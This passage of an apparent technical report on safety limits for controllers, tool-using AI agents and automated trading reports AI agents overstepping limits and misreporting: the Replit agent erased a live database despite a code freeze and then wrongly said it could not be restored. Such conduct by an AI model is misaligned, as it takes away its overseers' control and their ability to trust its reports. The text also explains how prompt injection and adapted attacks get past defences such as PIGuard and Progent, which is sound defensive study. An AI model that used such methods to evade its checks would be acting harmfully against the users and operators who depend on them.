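An error in a limit matters most when the system operates at that limit. Suppose engineers set a limit of 1, but the true safe maximum is 0.95. A controller whose commands are spread evenly between 0 and 1 exceeds the safe maximum 5% of the time, while a controller that always chooses 1 exceeds it every time.

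Penalizing a model each time a guardrail intervenes does little to move its proposals further inside the limit. If the limit is 1, the penalty can bring a proposal down from 3 to 1, but at 1 the guardrail no longer intervenes and the penalty disappears. A penalty that counts future interventions may move the proposal further inside, but only if operating at the limit leads to interventions later.

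The more direct remedy is a safety margin, which places the enforced limit inside the true one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting commands to a point inside the safe range and having the model learn how far inside that point should be, but they leave this for future research.

The size of the margin depends on the errors it has to cover. If a measured quantity is normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation of 0.05, a controller that aims at the limit exceeds it half the time. Aiming 0.1 below the limit reduces this to about 2%, and aiming 0.15 below reduces it to about 0.14%. Neither margin is enough if the sensor always reads 0.2 too low.

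A margin also reduces performance, and the controller will usually operate at the new, tighter limit. After months without an accident, the owner may conclude that the margin is unnecessary. If the owner removes it, the controller will move back to the old limit, where a small error is enough to cause harm.

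## How are software agents that act through tools limited?

A software agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email client, a database or a payment system. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a structured call that names a tool and gives a value for each argument, such as `issue_refund(order=5512, amount=150)`. An ordinary program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. A guardrail can inspect the call before the tool runs, just as the checker at the waterworks inspects a pump rate.

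### Familiar limits on tool calls

Most of the limits from earlier sections have a counterpart here:

| Limit | Example for an agent |
|---|---|
| Masking | The model can choose only from an approved list of tools |
| Range limit | A payment may not exceed $200, and files must come from one folder |
| Slew-rate limit | A price may change by at most 10% a day |
| Action-frequency limit | 30 calls a minute, enforced with a token bucket (Section 3) |
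| Cumulative limit | $2,000 or 500 calls in one session |
| Delay before an irreversible step | A deleted file stays recoverable for a week |

OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit software-security organisation, recommends capping the number of tool calls, outgoing requests and steps for each agent and each session. The caps should be tighter for agents that read untrusted content. An agent that reaches a hard limit should stop cleanly, with a log entry and an alert. But if an agent runs out of calls after cancelling a customer's old flight and before booking the new one, the customer has no flight. A checker can prevent this by refusing to start a group of linked steps unless the agent can finish them all within its remaining limits.

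A delay gives a person time to cancel a mistaken action, while an approval requirement blocks the action until a person agrees to it. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose sorting actions into tiers by how hard they are to undo. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and sending an email or a payment would need the full set of checks and approval. This is meant to keep approval requests rare, because people who see too many start to approve them without reading. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and report no test of these tiers on an agent.

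All of these limits work best on narrow tools. A refund tool has a few arguments with obvious ranges, but a tool that runs any database command takes a single piece of text, which might read one row or delete every table. A checker would have to understand the command language to tell which.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent answer complaints and issue refunds. The refund tool takes an order number, an amount and the account to pay. The checker applies four rules: no refund may exceed $200, refunds may total at most $2,000 a day, each order may receive only one refund, and the money must go to the account that paid for the order. Each of these harmful calls breaks just one rule:

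| Harmful call | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| The agent misplaces a decimal point and refunds $1,500 for a $150 coat | $200 per refund |
| A fault makes the agent refund every customer $150, and it has already issued 13 refunds | $2,000 a day |
| The agent receives no confirmation of a $150 refund and issues it again | One refund per order |
| An email persuades the agent to send a customer's $150 refund to a stranger | Recipient matched to the order |

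The last rule works only if the checker looks up the paying account in the shop's own records. A simpler design removes the account from the tool's arguments, so the tool always pays the original account.

The checker should also record each refund before paying it, and delete the record if the payment fails. If it records refunds only after paying them, and two copies of the agent request a refund for the same order at the same moment, both requests pass.

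Suppose a customer who has received the coat claims that it never arrived. The agent refunds $150 to the customer's own account, and the call passes all four rules. The agent would make the same call for an honest customer whose coat was lost, so a rule that checks only the call can't block one refund and allow the other. The shop would need other evidence, such as a delivery record. The rules still limit the total loss from false claims to $2,000 a day.

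The four rules also allow a $200 refund on a $40 order. A fifth rule can prevent this by capping each refund at the price paid, which makes it a context-dependent limit.

### Why text is harder to check than a number

A range check can reject an impossible sensor reading (Section 4), but an agent's inputs are mostly text, and harmful text can look normal. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

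The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request and every document as one sequence of text. Database software had a similar problem, and programmers solved it by sending commands and values separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. Developers can train a language model to give documents less authority than the user, or mark where a document begins and ends. However, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods generally depend on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee.

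A filter cannot delete every instruction from the text an agent reads, because the agent needs some of them to do its work. "Please send the signed form to the accountant" may be a routine request in one email and an attack in another. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the filter would remove the items the agent was asked to carry out.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a fixed set of attacks and against attacks adapted to each defence. PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for hostile instructions, stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent using the model GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agents needed.

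With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user's request was vague and left the choice of action to a document, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more precise request.

Newer models resist the standard attacks much better. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without added defence, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The researchers warn that these results don't show general immunity, because in large trials some adapted attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested.

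### Checking calls with rules

Designers can check what the agent tries to do after reading the text, instead of judging the text itself. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that do this. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply whenever the agent is about to transfer money, check whether the recipient is a family member, and ask the user to confirm if not. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

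The researchers first tested 25 hand-written rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using a benchmark of risky requests called RedCode-Exec. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent had not written the risky code the request described. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would catch other risks.

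In a second test, on the SafeAgentBench benchmark, an agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average task took about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 for the coding agent.

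An AgentSpec rule intervenes when its condition is met, so a danger that nobody wrote a rule for goes through. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Progent*, takes the opposite approach and blocks every call that no rule allows. It handles each call as follows:

1. It finds the rules for the tool that the call names.
2. It checks the rules that forbid calls. If one matches the arguments, it blocks the call.
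3. It checks the rules that allow calls. If one matches, it runs the tool.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

When Progent blocks a call, it normally gives the model the reason, so that the agent can try another way to do the user's task. If someone forgets to write a rule, Progent refuses the call, which is usually less harmful than allowing an unsafe one.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, office and chat tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

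Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. The false refund claim also uses only permitted actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes 14 cases, 78% of those it classified, to the attack and the legitimate task using the same type of action.

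### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents documents from choosing the agent's actions. If a user asks the agent to find the landlord's latest email and pay the rent it mentions, CaMeL works roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and pays the landlord.
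2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program step by step.
3. When a step requires reading the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can apply rules based on that origin, such as one that lets only an address from the user's contacts receive a payment.

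A hostile sentence in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model has already written the program. But the sentence could still make the second model return the wrong amount, so a cap on payments is as useful with CaMeL as without it.

This separation also makes some tasks impossible. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a to-do list requires, the planning model cannot plan the steps because it cannot read the list. Even for simpler tasks, the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any. For their tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format.

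They tested CaMeL on groups of agents in which one agent delegates work to others. On MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo, giving each agent its own CaMeL system cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, averaged over five models. They switched off the rules in step 4, so the improvement came from the separation alone. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which suggests that it shrinks as models improve.

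The few attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. The first agent treated some text as data but included it in its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as instructions. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter to keep external text out of the instructions. After that, no attack succeeded, but the share of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points. The same precaution applies to any guardrail that trusts its user, because in a chain of agents the user may be another agent.

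### What protection costs

In 2026 several research groups compared Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo:

| Comparison | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *Kairos* (2026) | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |

Both papers promote a competing system and use their own adaptations or configurations of the older designs. Their figures for CaMeL are well below the 67% of tasks that Tallam and Miller cite for the original system, so the numbers depend heavily on the model and the set-up. The ranking is more reliable. The AutoDojo tests also found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points in those tests,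 and 7.7% of the adapted attacks got past it with GPT-4o-mini.

CaMeL is also slower. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which likewise presents a rival system, measured 26.6 seconds per run for CaMeL and 4.3 for Progent. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured 6.7 seconds for Progent on ordinary tasks and 9.4 under attack. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL took 105 seconds per task with one model and 165 with another. These tests used different models and conditions, so figures are directly comparable only within a single test.

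*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports the cost of running a version of CaMeL that operates a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, this version increased the text that the models produced about 35-fold and cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents a task. That expense is easier to justify for approving a large payment than for sorting routine email.

### Limits written for each task

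A fixed policy has to allow every call that any task might need. An assistant that sometimes sends email must therefore be allowed to send it even while it is only summarising the inbox, when a hostile message could make it forward private data. A policy written for the current task can forbid sending email, or allow it only to Alice if the user asked for an update to Alice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends this approach to the data that a tool returns and to the permissions that one agent passes to another.

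Nobody can write such a policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write it. The model bases its first policy on only the user's request and the list of tools. In Shi and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, this first policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

Some tasks need more permissions once the agent has read something, and then the policy has to change. The danger is that the text the agent has just read may be hostile and may influence the model that writes the new policy. Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* with the proposed one *P*′ using a solver, a program that proves or disproves logical statements. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

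*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Restricting messages from "anyone" to "Alice" passes this test. Adding an email tool fails it, and so does replacing Alice with Bob. Any change that fails needs approval, which the user can give case by case or by a standing rule. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests needed it.

The protection depends on how carefully someone reviews those approvals. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every change automatically, which gave the 1.0% result. The solver could not stop any change in that test, so the result reflects the models' judgement, not the mathematical guarantee. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attacks succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results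 could lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. The solver prevents this from happening unnoticed, but it cannot stop a user from approving the change.

A model can also write poor limits when no one is attacking it. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87% of risky programs. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples. Others were too rigid. For example, the model banned a robot from pouring anything when asked to prevent harmful spills, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For self-driving cars, the model's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

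Policies that are too strict mostly result in unfinished tasks. In the *Agent-Sentry* comparison, Progent completed 93.7% of ordinary tasks on one set of benchmarks but 69.2% on another. The paper attributes the drop to Progent's reliance on lists of allowed calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests should report wrongly refused calls and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

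The safest arrangement combines the two kinds of policy, like the inner and outer limits in Section 5. Progent applies fixed rules first, and a policy for a single task cannot permit anything those rules forbid. In the refund example, people would set the $200 cap and the daily total, and the policy for each conversation would permit a refund only on the order the customer is asking about. If a model writes that policy badly, the shop still cannot lose more than $2,000 a day.

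### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked.

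The code freeze was only text in the model's input, with no software to enforce it, and the agent had write access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion "should never be possible". He announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code.

Separating the databases protects the live data better than repeating the instruction, because an agent without access to that data cannot delete it, whatever text the model produces. The backup also worked as a delay before an irreversible step. OWASP similarly says that operators must be able to contain an agent without relying on its cooperation. Such measures have become more urgent because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted beyond their authorised scope.

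### Anthropic's shop

For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a language model, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through a chat service. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (June 2025), customers talked the agent into many discounts, and it gave some items away and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

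A price floor in ordinary code would have prevented the sales below cost. The checker could have refused any price less than 10% above what the shop had paid, whatever customers said to the agent. The agent could still have bought stock that nobody wanted.

Anthropic's second report, in December 2025, describes newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the procedures, but it had changed too many things at once to measure their effect separately.

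Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, whose approval was required for generous treatment of customers. The manager approved about eight times as many of these requests as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled. The manager was a language model too, so it could be as lenient as the agent it supervised. A limit on discounts alone would not have restricted refunds or store credit, so a shop that wants to limit what its agent gives away needs one limit on the combined total of all three.

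## What has happened in automated trading, where limits are compulsory?

US and European law requires firms that trade automatically to limit the orders their software sends. When those limits fail badly, regulators investigate and publish their findings, including how much money the firm lost. Few other uses of automation leave such a detailed public record.

Two of the best-documented failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, began with human mistakes and conventional software, and the regulators describe no learned model in either case. They are still relevant because the compulsory checks apply to an order whatever kind of program produced it.

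### What the rules require

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when they pass on customers' orders. The European Union's equivalent, known as RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. The two rules require these checks before an order reaches the exchange:

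| Check | Required by | What it stops | Does the limit move with the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Both | An order worth more than a set sum | No |
| Maximum order volume | Both | An order for too many shares | Only if the firm defines it as a share of normal daily trading |
| Price collar | Both | An order priced too far from a reference price | Yes, if the reference is the current price |
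| Duplicate check | US | An order that appears to repeat an earlier one | No |
| Message limit | EU | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | No |
| Repeated-execution throttle | EU | A strategy that has run more than a set number of times | No |
| Credit, capital or market-risk limit | Both | Orders that would expose the firm to too much loss | Partly: RTS 6 requires firms to adjust it for prices and for how easily shares can be sold |

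Neither rule gives figures for these limits, so each firm chooses its own. The throttle is latched, like some backup controllers in Section 6. After it stops a strategy, a designated member of staff has to switch the strategy back on.

The value and volume limits can each stop orders that the other would allow. If a share costs €20, a value limit of €1 million allows an order for 50,000 shares. If a faulty data feed shows a price of €0.20, the same limit allows 5 million shares, and only the volume limit can stop the order.

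A price collar that moves with the market can allow a large fall in small steps. Suppose each sale may be priced at most 5% below the previous trade. Ten successive sales at that limit would take the price from €20 to about €12 without breaking the collar. RTS 6 requires firms to apply collars over a period of time as well as to each order, which can catch such a run.

The total that a firm checks against its limit has to include orders that the exchange has not yet completed. If a firm with a $10 million limit counts only completed trades, its software could send twenty orders of $1 million before the first one is completed. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

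Both rules also restrict who may change or override the limits. The US rule, reproduced in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, requires a broker to keep the financial checks under its exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen them. Under RTS 6, a firm may send a blocked order only after its risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it, and the exception covers only that trade.

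### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The code counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete.
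2. In 2005 Knight moved the count to another part of the program. It did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.
4. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
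5. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.
6. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

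The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped them. Knight had several other controls:

| Existing control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders | They came before SMARS, which created the extra orders |
| Price limit of 9.5% from the best available price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 did |
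| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out outstanding orders, and no automatic limit covered the whole firm |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | No software enforced it |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

A cumulative limit on each parent order would have caught the fault:

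shares already traded + shares in outstanding child orders ≤ shares in the parent order

According to the SEC, Knight lacked controls such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS.

An automatic cap on the whole firm's positions would also have reduced the loss. If the unwanted positions grew evenly to their total of $6.65 billion, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. They would have passed the account's $2 million limit within a second and a firm-wide cap of $100 million in about 40 seconds. Knight's automatic shutdowns, which were based on profits and losses, covered only certain strategies in one trading group.

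Knight's staff had reviewed its controls when the SEC's rule took effect and concluded that the controls complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it could not reveal that one was missing. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that desk's system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

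Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated an order that Citigroup's London broker placed on 2 May 2022. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of shares traded together. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

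The trader missed the mistake because a price was missing. The trader checked a field that shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The data feed for the price was unavailable, so the software used −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. If the software had marked the −1 as a substitute, as Section 4 recommends, the trader would have had a reason to look further.

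The order system then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) states that 65 of them concerned hard limits and the rest soft limits. One soft limit, set at $100 million, covered the whole basket, but its warning showed only that the total was unavailable because market data was missing.

The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once, without scrolling through them. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". After an incident in November 2020, a Citigroup trader who had closed a similar warning explained that such warnings appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Hospital staff also override frequent warnings (Section 10).

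The FCA traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader intended to sell | – | $58 million |
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained available to sell until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
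| Citigroup actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits allowed each order to contain up to 200 million shares and be worth up to $2 billion. The average order in the intended basket would have been worth about $166,000, so the value limit was about 12,000 times as large.

Citigroup had no hard limit in London on the basket's total value. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that this limit would have stopped the entire order in London. A hard limit based on each stock's average daily trading would also have stopped it. Citigroup had such a limit, at 95% of daily volume, but applied it only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

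The orders that got through went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day to match each stock's usual trading pattern. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled them, Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached this algorithm. The algorithm was designed to divide large orders, not to catch mistakes, but selling gradually gave people time to intervene, as a slew-rate limit does.

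Limits on the rate of messages accounted for at least 226 of the suspension alerts. A limit on price movements suspended only 8 orders. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

The trading system also produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the covering team did not pass them on. When the market fell, the covering team phoned trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader had found the mistake by noticing an unexpected figure in a separate risk system.

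An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. Within two weeks of the incident, the bank had added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets and cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. It also returned the price limit to 5% and applied the 95% volume limit to orders for its algorithms.

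### Two earlier incidents at Citigroup

A limit can contribute to a loss by stopping only part of a transaction. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell that many shares at the same closing price, so the two orders would cancel out.

The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff initially noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no limit on the price. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A checker can prevent such losses by accepting or rejecting linked orders together, as with the linked steps of the software agent in Section 8.

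In January 2021 Citigroup's staff switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the check that blocked duplicate orders. In May the router started generating about 600 orders a second for one stock, and it had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it.

The exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's monitoring relied on alerts from the disabled check, so it showed nothing unusual. A separate count of outgoing orders would have revealed the fault. Engineers can also test whether a check still works by sending a harmless order that it should reject.

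### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reported on ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten adequately checked orders before sending them, and in most cases they had adjusted the limits to the type of algorithm and asset. Firms introduced new algorithms gradually, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

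The weaknesses were mostly in management and testing. Some firms had not clearly defined or recorded who was responsible for each control, and some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how the controls worked. Some firms tested their algorithms in too few simulated market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, confirms that the regulator used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they improved.

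The review drew on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, so it is better evidence that the controls existed than that they would all work in an emergency.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reached a less favourable conclusion when they examined in 2024 how firms check their orders. Most firms had checks, but their methods varied and were not always robust, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes the review as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which happened on the day of Citigroup's mistaken order.

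ESMA (2026) followed this with guidance for national regulators in February 2026. It covers management, testing, checks on orders and the use of outside suppliers, and also discusses artificial intelligence. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the guidance is not binding.

JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if a program determines any individual detail of an order, even when a person is involved. A firm therefore cannot avoid the compulsory limits by having a person approve orders whose price or timing a learned model has chosen. The definition excludes programs that only route orders or process completed trades. ESMA's guidance also addresses how the trading rules fit with the EU's AI Act.

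### Totals, owners and review dates

Citigroup's new limit of $250 million per order would allow a basket of 349 orders to be worth about $87 billion, so the $4 billion limit on the basket is still necessary. A program that repeatedly sent $3 billion baskets would stay within both limits, and only a cap on the firm's total exposure could stop it.

That cap has to cover every system that can send orders. The final check should also run just before orders reach the exchange. Knight's checks ran earlier, so they could not catch orders that its router created afterwards. Many firms in the FCA's 2025 review ran their checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Citigroup had tested its systems only one at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that testing trades across several systems could have exposed gaps between them.

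Each limit also needs a named owner whose approval the software requires before anyone changes it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size of automatic price quotes without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised the maximum. The traders did not know they needed approval. An internal audit in 2020 found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft limits.

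Finally, firms need to recalibrate limits regularly. Citigroup had a reason to loosen its price limit in March 2020, but the looser limit stayed in place for more than two years. Firms can prevent this by giving every temporary change an expiry date, after which the old limit returns unless the owner renews the change.

An annual review is not always enough. Citigroup reviewed many of its limits each year, but its 2021 review missed one that staff had recorded incorrectly. The records also omitted some checks in the order system that handled the 2022 basket. A review should therefore start from the limits in the running software and compare them with the records.

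### Missing evidence

Firms rarely publish the losses their limits prevented, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the limits work or which ones prevent the most harm. They also rarely publish how many legitimate orders their limits block, which makes it hard to judge whether a limit is too tight.

Citigroup is a partial exception, because the FCA published the value of the orders that the firm's controls kept from reaching the trading algorithm, which was $255 billion. This figure doesn't show how much money the controls saved, because without them the algorithm would still have sold gradually, and the trader might still have cancelled after 14 minutes.

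The public record also contains little evidence of how well these limits would restrain a learned model. Citigroup's basket was more than 7,000 times too large, and Knight's router made an average of about 19,000 trades for each parent order. Simple limits can catch errors that extreme. But a learned model could lose money through a series of bad trades of ordinary size at ordinary prices, just as the refund agent in Section 8 could pay a false claim that broke none of its rules. A cap on the firm's total exposure would limit the size of the resulting position, but it would not prevent repeated small losses on positions that the model opens and closes. The firm would also need a limit on its accumulated losses to stop those.

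## Why do harmful actions still get through?

When a harmful command gets past a guardrail, an investigator can first check whether the guardrail worked as designed. If it did, its limits permit the harm, so repairing it will not help. If it did not, perhaps because someone had raised a limit or a sensor had failed, restoring the original design may be enough.

### Permitted commands at the wrong moment

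A steering limit loose enough for bends also lets a car leave its lane on a straight road (Section 3). Doing nothing can be harmful too. In the Tempe crash, driving on at about 43 miles an hour broke none of the software's limits.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested a version of openpilot that used a neural network to locate lane lines in camera images. They took 40 ten-second recordings of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, and digitally added misleading markings to the road surface. They tried to draw the car to the left and to the right in each recording, giving 80 cases. An attempt succeeded if the car drifted far enough to leave its lane (0.735 metres on a highway, 0.285 metres on a local road) within 2.5 seconds, their figure for an average driver's reaction time. At least 97.5% of the attempts succeeded, after about 0.9 seconds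 on average.

The software did limit the steering. The angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees between one camera image and the next. At 45 miles an hour, a single misread image could therefore move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. But the network misread one image after another, and each misreading turned the wheel further. The sideways acceleration then grows steadily, so the drift grows with the cube of time. By a rough calculation, the largest drift after *n* images is

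drift ≈ 0.1 × *n*³ millimetres

At 20 images a second, the drift reaches 10 centimetres after half a second and 80 after a full second. Halving the slew-rate limit would increase the time the car takes to drift a given distance by only about 26%. To give a driver the full 2.5 seconds on a local road, the limit would have to be more than 40 times lower, and the car would then turn into ordinary bends much too late. Openpilot's documented limits still allow a drift of 1 metre in 0.9 seconds (Section 3).

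In a driving simulator, the misled car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The researchers tried five standard ways of cleaning up the camera images, but at least 99% of the attacks still worked at settings that left normal driving unharmed. The study covered only openpilot, and the researchers never drove a real car over real markings.

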